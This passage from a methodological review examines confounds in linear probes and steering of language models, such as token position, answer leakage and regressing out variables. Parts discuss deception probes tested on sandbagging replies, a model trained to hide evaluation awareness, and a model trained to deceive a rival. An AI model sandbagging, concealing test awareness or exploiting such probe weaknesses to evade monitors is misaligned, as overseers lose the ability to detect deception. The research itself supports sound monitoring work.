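Swapping the colon for a full stop hardly changed the direction, especially in the later layers, where the truth of a statement becomes readable. The rest of the prompt had a much larger effect. The question had little effect without the word "Answer", and "Answer:" had some effect even after the meaningless sentence "Green table running bright." The same full stop token gave very different directions after "France" and after "Answer".

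"Answer" follows both true and false statements, so its own vector cancels out of the comparison, and the change must come from something that varies with the truth of the statement. At "Answer", the model may be preparing to say whether the statement is true. Or the activation at the full stop after "France" may reflect the country's name and how expected it was, and these may matter less at later tokens. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's replies, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

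The question also helped probes transfer between tasks. With it, a probe trained on two-step sums separated true from false facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. Transfer between bare statements was weak. The model may represent truth in the same way for sums and facts, but the probe could also be detecting the upcoming "Yes" or "No", which both tasks share. When an unrelated sentence replaced the question, transfer was about as poor as for bare statements. This fits the second explanation, because without a question the model has no answer to prepare. It also fits the first if the model checks whether a statement is true only when asked.

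### Averaging a whole reply or its last four tokens

The choice of tokens can reverse the apparent effect of a change in the texts. In an experiment posted online in September 2026, a researcher trained deception probes on 287 role-playing replies and tested them on 912 replies from a study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A larger model had written the replies, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only read them. One probe used the average activation over the whole reply, and a separately trained probe used the average over the last four tokens.

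The researcher then replaced each test reply with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option the original reply chose. The table gives the AUROC for ranking deceptive replies above honest ones.

| Tokens averaged | Original replies | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

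The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher later found that the code had split some training replies incorrectly. After the fix, the difference was 0.395.

In the first row, the AUROC rose, but the fixed sentence removed most of the separation between the groups. The original AUROC of 0.221 means that the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones, and reversing its scores would give 0.779. After the replacement, reversing them would give only 0.572. In the second row, the separation changed direction and became slightly larger.

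With the fixed sentence, the replies differ only in the chosen option, so any separation must come from that option or from the question before it. This is a serious concern because a question's source, such as the test it came from, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could score high or low by recognising types of question without detecting deception, and the researcher doesn't know whether the probes did this. The opposite changes also appeared within each source, but one source had only 21 deceptive replies and another only 29 honest ones.

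The researcher cautions that the result comes from one held-out model, in the same family as one of the two models used to design the test, and that the whole-reply score barely changed in early tests on Gemma-2-9B. The test used only one fixed sentence, which always put the answer near the end. Using it also removed the reasoning on which the original labels were based, so the new replies may not express deception at all. Still, the experiment shows that a deception probe's AUROC is hard to interpret unless the study reports which tokens it averaged.

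### Searching for the best position

Two studies from 2026 compared several positions before choosing one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and turned the choices into a preference score for each task. They then trained probes to predict the score from activations on a prompt containing only that task. They considered activations at the marker that closes the user's turn, the marker that names the assistant's role, and the newline just before the reply, as well as an average over the task's own tokens.

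In Gemma, the correlations with the preference scores at the three positions at the end of the prompt were within 0.01 of one another, and averaging over the task's tokens gave a visibly lower correlation. Gilg and colleagues chose the end-of-turn marker for Gemma and the final newline for Qwen.

Their activation patching suggests that the marker they chose for Gemma also stores the model's answer when it chooses between two tasks. When they replaced the activation at that marker with one from a prompt listing the same two tasks in the opposite order, the model switched its choice in 57 per cent of cases. In a smaller test, the switch rate was 84 per cent when the activation came from a prompt with the same tasks and 31 per cent when it came from a prompt with two unrelated tasks. The activation therefore seems to hold both the position of the chosen task and its identity.

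The probe was trained on prompts with one task, so it can't simply be detecting a coming "A" or "B". But it could be partly detecting a coming refusal, since the model prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones. Steering with the probe's direction also overrides refusals of harmful requests, so the direction is at least related to refusal. However, adding the direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's almost completely controlled which task Gemma chose, which would be surprising if the direction reflected only the form of the reply. The average over the task's tokens is probably the reading least affected by the coming reply, but the search did not select it.

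Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign with ten probes at 11 token positions. They had built the probes on the original model, which almost never writes the sign, so the probes could not have learned to detect that the model was about to write it.

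Donnelly and colleagues name the last token before the reasoning begins as the strongest position. The best probe there had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts, but the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions tested at that position was higher, at 0.692. The highest of the 110 medians, 0.687, came from another probe at the first token of the user's message. Causal attention prevents the activation there from depending on the rest of the message.

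In BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The probe that did best before the reasoning scored 0.979 at the first token of these prompts, higher than at any other position. It scored only 0.330 at the first token of real user conversations. A search on BBH alone would therefore have selected the first token, which reveals only how the prompt begins.

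### Why accuracy can favor the confound

Searching for the highest accuracy favors anything that separates the two groups, including the model's answer. The table compares two positions in a hypothetical case where the answer always matches the property. In this case, the property and the answer change the activation in perpendicular directions, and their effects are measured in standard deviations of the remaining variation. The scores use the difference-in-means direction from the ordinary texts.

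| Position | Effect of property | Effect of answer | AUROC, ordinary texts | AUROC, equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token before the question | 1.5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.5 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The search would pick the end of the prompt because it scores 0.98 and the other position scores 0.86. On texts with equal answers, the direction from the end of the prompt is barely better than chance, while the one from the rejected position works as well as before. Testing on new texts of the same kind as those used in the search would not reveal the mistake.

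Testing on new texts does correct for a separate problem, which is that the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) chose each layer using two-thirds of the words in its test and scored it on the rest. Taking the highest score instead would have inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test data inflated the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191.

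Researchers also have to keep minimal pairs together when they split the data into training and test sets. A random split often separates a pair, so the test example is a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), accuracy at layer 8 was 24 per cent with a random split and 56 per cent with the pairs kept together. Scores from the random split would be useless for choosing a layer or a position.

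### Fixing the choice in advance

The simplest protection is to choose the token position from the prompt's structure before looking at any scores. A token between the text and a later question is a good choice if the texts are crossed or share their endings.

If a search is necessary, the researcher can rank positions by how well they separate held-out equal-answer pairs or discordant cases. In the table above, this would select the token before the question. The researcher can still report overall accuracy but should not use it to choose the position.

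Another option is to choose the tokens and averaging method on one set of data and keep that choice for the rest. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token, an average and all tokens in Llama-3.3-70B, testing probes on different kinds of statement from those they were trained on. It chose the average and used it for every other model, but chose the layer separately for each. Testing this way lowers the score of a probe that relies on a cue found in only one kind of statement, but not of one that relies on an answer shared by all of them. The deception experiment similarly chose its four-token window on one model and fixed it before testing on another.

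A study that chooses its tokens or averaging method after seeing the results can at least disclose that. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chose settings on two runs and scored them on a third, but states that the setting for its main analysis was chosen after looking at the full search. Reporting the scores at every position would also let readers see whether a result depends on a single position. Even when the position is fixed in advance, the result should be compared with simple baselines, such as a classifier given only the ending.

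### Probes that learn where to look

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In the version that EleutherAI, a research group, describes, the score with a single set of weights is

score = Σₜ wₜ · (v · hₜ), with wₜ proportional to exp(q · hₜ + b · t),

where hₜ is the activation at token t, the vectors v and q and the number b are learned, and the weights add up to 1. A very large b puts all the weight on the last token, so a last-token probe is a special case.

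Probes with eight sets of token weights mostly beat simple averages on one collection of data sets, but were not clearly better than last-token probes on another. They may also need many examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested probes for truth and found that the last token worked best with 100 labelled examples, while learned weights over the last few positions did better with 10,000. Many sets of minimal pairs are closer in size to 100.

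Training an attention probe amounts to searching over positions, because it sets the attention weights to improve accuracy. It therefore carries the same risk of selecting the answer, but a researcher can inspect the weights. On a set of short biographies, EleutherAI found that the probe attended to gender-related words, which would be a clear warning if the probe was meant to predict occupation.

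Token-level probes use a separate label for each token. *Try training token-level probes*, an online post about a short experiment, describes a probe that marks the words that make a statement false, such as "London" in "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London". Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the tokens in about 100 question-and-answer pairs, and the probe read activations from a model with half a billion parameters. On new examples of the same kind, the probe mostly highlighted the false words. It classified whole statements better than a probe trained on averages, but it used a different test set for that comparison. It also worked less well on statements in another format.

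Like the plausibility directions, this probe may partly detect unexpected words, since "London" is both false and an unlikely continuation. Testing it on statements that are true but surprising, or false but widely believed, would help distinguish falsehood from unexpectedness.

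## Baselines, statistical adjustment and interventions

Crossed texts and equal-answer pairs take work to write, and many published comparisons have neither. Researchers can still use their existing texts and activations to look for an effect of the ending or the answer. Most of these checks are easy to run, but one of the most common, regressing out the answer, can give a meaningless result.

### Probing before the first layer

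At layer zero, before the model has done any processing, the activation at a token is that token's starting vector. GPT-2 and some other models also add a vector for the token's position in the text. A probe at layer zero can use only these vectors, so if it separates plausible from implausible sentences at the last word, the last words differ between the conditions. At a fixed token such as the full stop, the probe should perform at chance. If it does better in a model with position vectors, the texts may differ in length. If it does better in a model without them, the code is probably reading the wrong token.

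Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes to tell positive from negative adjectives, using the average activation over each prompt in Gemma 3 1B. None of the test adjectives appeared in the training set. The layer-zero probe was still 100 per cent accurate, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar starting vectors.

Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. In this crossed design, neither the adjective nor the "not" predicts the label by itself. Accuracy was now 50 per cent at layer zero and rose to 100 per cent by layer 8.

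The rise in accuracy is informative because crossing had removed the single-word cues. When activations are read at a full stop, accuracy starts at chance whether or not the comparison is confounded, and attention can copy the ending to that position in the first layer. A rise from chance at a fixed token is therefore not evidence against the confound.

Moving to a deeper layer doesn't reliably remove the last word's identity. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes identify a token best in the earliest layers and worst in the middle ones, and partly recover later. But wording also distorted the models' representations most often in the middle layers, so a probe's failure to identify the word does not show that the word no longer affects the representation.

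### Predictors that use only the text

A text-only baseline predicts the label from the words, without any activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks questions by how demanding they are. The probes were 90 per cent accurate, against 16.7 per cent for guessing, but a classifier given only weighted word counts reached 73 per cent. Using activations therefore improved accuracy by 73 points over guessing but by only 17 over word counts.

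A harder test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong label. On 220 such queries, probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) identified the kind of capability a query calls for with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with about 62 per cent for two text-only classifiers. Simple word cues are therefore unlikely to explain the probes' accuracy, but their advantage could come from subtler features of the text that those classifiers can't use.

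*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a second language model as its baseline. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail that model's replies with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. A probe on a one-billion-parameter model that had not written the replies reached 0.72, which suggests that much of the information was available from the prompt alone. The paper acknowledges that the gap may also arise because the larger model encodes the prompt in more detail. In research on plausibility or harmfulness, a similar gap could come from the larger model's own upcoming answer.

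In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), probes separated German texts written by people from those written by AI, even though the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The answers therefore can't explain the probes' success. But classifiers based on short word sequences also separated the texts well, so the probes may have relied on wording.

The two most useful baselines are a classifier given only the closing words and one given only the model's answer. If the answer matches the property in 90 per cent of texts, the second classifier is 90 per cent accurate, and a probe with the same accuracy provides no evidence that it detects more than the answer.

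An order-blind baseline uses the words or events in a text but not their order. In an experiment posted online, researchers wrote roughly 4,000 login sessions and tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B tracked each session's state, such as "logged in" or "locked" after three failed attempts. The text never named the state. A probe of the model's activations identified it 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for a text-only classifier.

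Cases where the same events could lead to different states were more informative. For example, a login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, while the reverse order leaves the user logged in. A method that ignores order can do no better than guess the most common state for each collection of events, which here would be right at most 60.4 per cent of the time. The probe was right 80.8 per cent of the time, so it must have used information about order.

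In the login example, the last event gives the state by itself, so a probe that detected only that event could beat the order-blind ceiling without any record of the rest of the session. A baseline limited to the last event would test this. The probe was also at chance (50.8 per cent) at distinguishing two failed attempts from a locked account in the ambiguous cases, where the model would have had to count.

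The researchers also trained probes on meaningless labels that depended only on a session's phrasing. The results showed that the early layers' high scores came partly from memorised templates, so the researchers used layer 18 even though layer 4 was the most accurate.

### Held-out endings and scores within each answer

A random split usually puts the same endings in the training and test sets, so a probe can succeed by memorising them. The researcher can instead hold out whole endings, for instance by training on every pair without "ice" or "fire" and testing on the rest. The probe then can't succeed by memorising particular words, but it can use similarities between words, as Leung's adjectives show, so the researcher should still check layer zero.

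Digits and other answers with many values allow the same kind of split, but yes-or-no answers do not. For those, the researcher can score the property separately within each answer, comparing plausible with implausible sentences first where the model is about to say "Yes" and then where it is about to say "No". In the earlier example with 200 sentences, if random variation hid the small effect of plausibility, the AUROC was about 0.90 across all the sentences but would be 0.5 within either answer.

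Two difficulties remain. First, each group contains few texts of one kind (ten in the example), and these are the model's mistakes, which may be unusual in other ways. Second, the model can answer "Yes" with more or less confidence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found that activations for correct and wrong answers separated more clearly when the model gave the two answers very different probabilities. A probe might therefore rank texts with the same answer by the model's confidence. Comparing texts that have similar answer probabilities as well as the same answer reduces this problem.

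### Regressing out the answer

Instead of splitting the texts by answer, many researchers subtract the answer's effect. They predict each number in the activation from the answer with a linear regression, subtract the prediction, and train a probe on what is left, called the residual. For a yes-or-no answer, this is the same as subtracting the mean activation of all texts with that answer:

r = h − mean(h | A).

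In the 200-sentence example, the difference in means was (0.2, 1.6), almost entirely along the answer axis. The mean activation is (0.18, 2) for "Yes" and (0.02, 0) for "No". Subtracting from each activation the mean for its answer, then taking the difference again, gives (0.072, 0), which lies entirely along the property axis, as intended. But this is only 36 per cent as long as the true effect of plausibility, (0.2, 0), because the subtraction also removed the part of that effect that was predictable from the answer.

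*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) gives the general rule that a fraction 1 − ρ² of the property's variance remains after adjustment, where ρ is the correlation between the property and the unwanted variable. When the property and the answer are both evenly split and the answer is right in a fraction q of the texts, ρ is 2q − 1.

| Answers that match the property | ρ | Variance of the property that survives |
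|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

The adjusted score is uncorrelated with the unwanted variable in every row, so checking that correlation can't show whether any of the property is left. In the last row, the property and the answer are the same label, so removing one removes the other, whatever the model represents.

### Three reasoning modes from three data sets

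Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They used 250 questions for each kind, drawn from a separate data set for each.

| Reasoning mode | Data set | Answer options |
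|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | 4 |
| Abduction | αNLI | 2 |

Sahoo and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the prompt, and every prompt ended with the same template. Linear probes were near chance in the early layers and 100 per cent accurate at layer 32 of 40. After the researchers regressed out the data set, the number of options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

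The conclusion doesn't follow, because every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. Regressing out the data set subtracts the mean activation of each data set, which is also the mean activation of each reasoning mode, so all three modes then have a mean of zero. The probe they used was logistic regression, which fits its training data best with every weight at zero when the classes are equally common and have the same mean. It then gives every question the same prediction and is right a third of the time.

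This would happen whether the model represented reasoning modes perfectly or represented only each data set's vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which slightly shrinks the fitted values, so the removal is nearly but not exactly complete. They recognise part of the problem, noting that a probe can't separate the mode from the data set here and listing the possible removal of genuine signal as a limitation. They leave an adjustment for only the number of options and the response length to future work.

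Their test of the number of options also looks wrong. A classifier given only this number was 33.3 per cent accurate, which is chance, yet they take the result as proof that the number is an easy cue. A classifier that answered "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would get all 250 αNLI questions and all 250 LogiQA questions right, or 500 of 750, which is 66.7 per cent. A classifier that chose the same mode every time would score 33.3 per cent, so theirs may not have fitted properly, or the number of options may have been coded wrongly.

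Even a correct figure would leave most of the separation unexplained, because the probe remained nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, which both have four options. Differences in vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning mode could each be responsible.

Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the intended mode 42.5 per cent of the time. They treat this as barely above chance, which is 33.3 per cent. If the figure covers all 750 questions, the sampling error is less than 2 points, so the 9-point gap is small but probably real. The gap could reflect differences in topic as easily as differences in reasoning.

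They also steered the model from one mode towards another on questions it had got wrong. Steering corrected 40.0 per cent of the answers, compared with 31.7 per cent for random directions, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well. The test used at most 15 questions, so the gap amounts to about one answer. A test this small could easily have missed a real effect.

The study shows that perfect probe accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes when the examples of each mode come from a different data set, as they do in many studies. The study does not show that the model lacks such modes.

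### Data in which the two labels differ

Adjustment can work only if the property and the unwanted variable don't always vary together. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests, using activations recorded before the model wrote any of it. Regressing out prompt length lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. The adjusted result is meaningful because long and short prompts can both lead to working code.

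Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes a simple game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change at random, so the answer's letter does not reveal the bit. On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*.

In a copy of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive the rival every time, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Regressing out the prescribed answer on ally trials would have removed the truth as well, so no adjustment of those trials could have separated the two. The second probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit, which appeared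 in the prompt.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar gain for probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test. A standard probe labelled 94.5 per cent of ordinary prompts as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. A probe trained on pairs in which format and context varied separately had an error of 7.2 per cent.

A researcher can also check whether an adjustment removed the intended information or just removed too much. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) subtracts from the activations whatever ordinary word vectors can predict, then runs two controls. One removes a random part of the activations with the same variance, and the other assigns the word vectors to the wrong items. If accuracy drops only with the correctly assigned word vectors, the drop must depend on their content. Sahoo's adjustment would probably pass both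 checks, because shuffled data-set labels would predict almost nothing, but the checks can't make up for labels that never differ.

Improvement on discordant cases after an adjustment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it can occur even when the original score had nothing wrong with it. Weon and Kang simulated a score that reflected only the property, which had a correlation of 0.8 with the unwanted variable. Adjusting the score raised the AUROC from 0.903 to 0.987 on cases where the unwanted variable pointed the wrong way, but lowered it from 0.973 to 0.748 overall.

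Regressing out the answer can also fail for plausibility and harmfulness, because the model's own judgment may differ from the true label. Suppose the activation reflects whether the model judges an event plausible, and the model always answers accordingly. Even if its answers match the true label only 90 per cent of the time, they always match its judgment, so regressing out the answer removes the judgment completely. The researcher would then find no representation of plausibility, even though the model has one based on its own judgment. Reversing half the questions avoids this problem.

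### What patching can establish

Baselines and adjustments address what information an activation contains, while activation patching tests whether the model uses that information. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also draws this distinction. Patching a whole activation does not show which part of it matters.

Patching at the end of the prompt may give a trivial positive result, because a last-layer activation from a "No" prompt produces "No" however the model reached that answer. Patches in earlier layers or at earlier tokens are more informative. When Zhang and McCoy asked models to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an active one, the effect of patching shifted from the subject's token in early layers to the final token in late ones, as Agarwal found for single facts.

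Laubrock patched activations between versions of a model from before and after a stage of chat training that changed its judgments of authorship. From the middle layers on, patching the tokens after the text transferred the change, while patching the text's own tokens did not. This supports reading activations at the text's own tokens to avoid capturing the answer, although Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgments in only two models.

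A patch with little or no effect is also hard to interpret. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish, with the outputs shuffled. They then replaced the final token's activation with one from a prompt whose examples were correct. Replacing it after every layer from a chosen one onwards produced the right answer for all 64 test prompts. Replacing it after the chosen layer alone had less than 2 per cent of the effect, perhaps because later layers collected information from the shuffled examples again.

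### Steering along an answer direction

Steering along a direction can change a model's answer simply because the direction contains the answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the model's output step to activations in earlier layers and counted how often the correct answer was the top token. Across 24 sets of prompts, the best layer's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked in five models.

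Billa computes each direction by subtracting activations on prompts with other answers from activations on prompts with the target answer, and measures success by the probability of that answer, so a link to the output is expected. The cases where steering failed are more informative. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a non-linear probe recovered the answer more than 70 per cent of the time in five kinds of task, but the output step never did and steering had no effect. Failed steering therefore doesn't show that information is absent.

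To separate correctness from the probability a model assigns to an answer, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. These probes could still pick out correct answers to new questions, presumably because models usually give correct answers a higher probability.

They then built a steering vector to favor correct answers and applied it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favored whichever answer the model already preferred, correct or not, so it seems to have strengthened the existing preference. The paper's subtitle, "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts", is broader than this question-answering evidence supports, but the result is a serious problem for studies that infer a concept from successful steering.

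Researchers who use random directions to control for disturbance need enough of them. If k of N random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so with 20 directions it can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048. Random directions may also have effects of their own. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), some Qwen models drifted towards English under random steering, so the chosen direction's effect has to be larger than that drift.

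As with the plausibility directions, random directions can't rule out the confound, because in a space of 5,120 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and the answer direction is typically about 0.014.

Directions built from other comparisons are a stricter test than random directions. In Shih and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the steering vector for turning verbs into the past tense produced 0.54 of the effect of patching all later layers. A random direction of the same length produced 0.18, but a vector made for a different task produced 0.67. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the vector for the intended task worked. For a plausibility direction, suitable comparisons would be a direction for "ice" against "fire" over all contexts and one for "Yes" against "No".

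The two vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations for the two kinds of prompt. When scaled down to that length, they had almost no effect. An effect that requires such long vectors may be weak evidence of how the model normally processes the text.

### Outputs that distinguish the property from the answer

Interventions are most convincing when the expected output depends on whether they change the representation of the property or that of the answer. The reply inversion test meets this condition for harmfulness, and patching between pairs with equal answers meets it for sums.

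Shih and colleagues built such a test around a puzzle in which a sequence of moves changes a hidden bit. They trained a Qwen model to write down the state after each move, then changed the bit inside the activation without changing the written text. The next output should depend on the next move if the edit changes the state, but not if it only inserts an answer.

In one version of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for control edits. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the move, the output changed to match. They also copied in activations from runs whose next output differed from the one the current move required. The model gave the output required by the current move 80 per cent of the time and the copied run's output 20 per cent. These activations evidently hold a state that the model uses.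 However, the model had been trained to write that state down, and ordinary models may not store properties so neatly.

The same approach works for steering if the researcher can swap the meanings of the answer labels, as Gao and colleagues did with letters. Let g₀ be the change that steering causes in the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

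S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2,

where S is the part that follows the meaning and T is the part tied to the label itself. If steering raises the preference for label 0 by 3 when it is correct and by 1 when it is wrong, S is 1 and T is 2, so most of the effect belongs to the label.

For the task vectors, S was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama. A vector that carried a general signal for "the correct answer" should have given a positive value. Without steering, Qwen followed the swapped labels in 93 per cent of cases and Llama in 70 per cent, so they had mostly understood the new meanings.

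The table matches each analysis to the explanation it can remove and the main one it leaves.

| Analysis | Explanation it can remove | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer zero, if at chance for the last word | The identity of that word | Combinations of words, and the coming answer |
| Text-only or order-blind baseline, if the probe clearly beats it | The wording that the baseline uses | Subtler features of the text, and the coming answer |
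| Held-out endings | Memorised closing words | Similarities between endings |
| Scoring within each answer | Which answer the model is about to give | The model's confidence in that answer |
| Regressing out the answer, if it varies separately from the property | The answer's average linear effect | Non-linear traces of the answer |
| Patching one token | That the model ignores the activation there | Any other information in the same activation |
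| Steering against random directions | Disturbance of any kind | The coming answer |
| Intervention with different predicted outputs | The coming answer | Features closely tied to the property |
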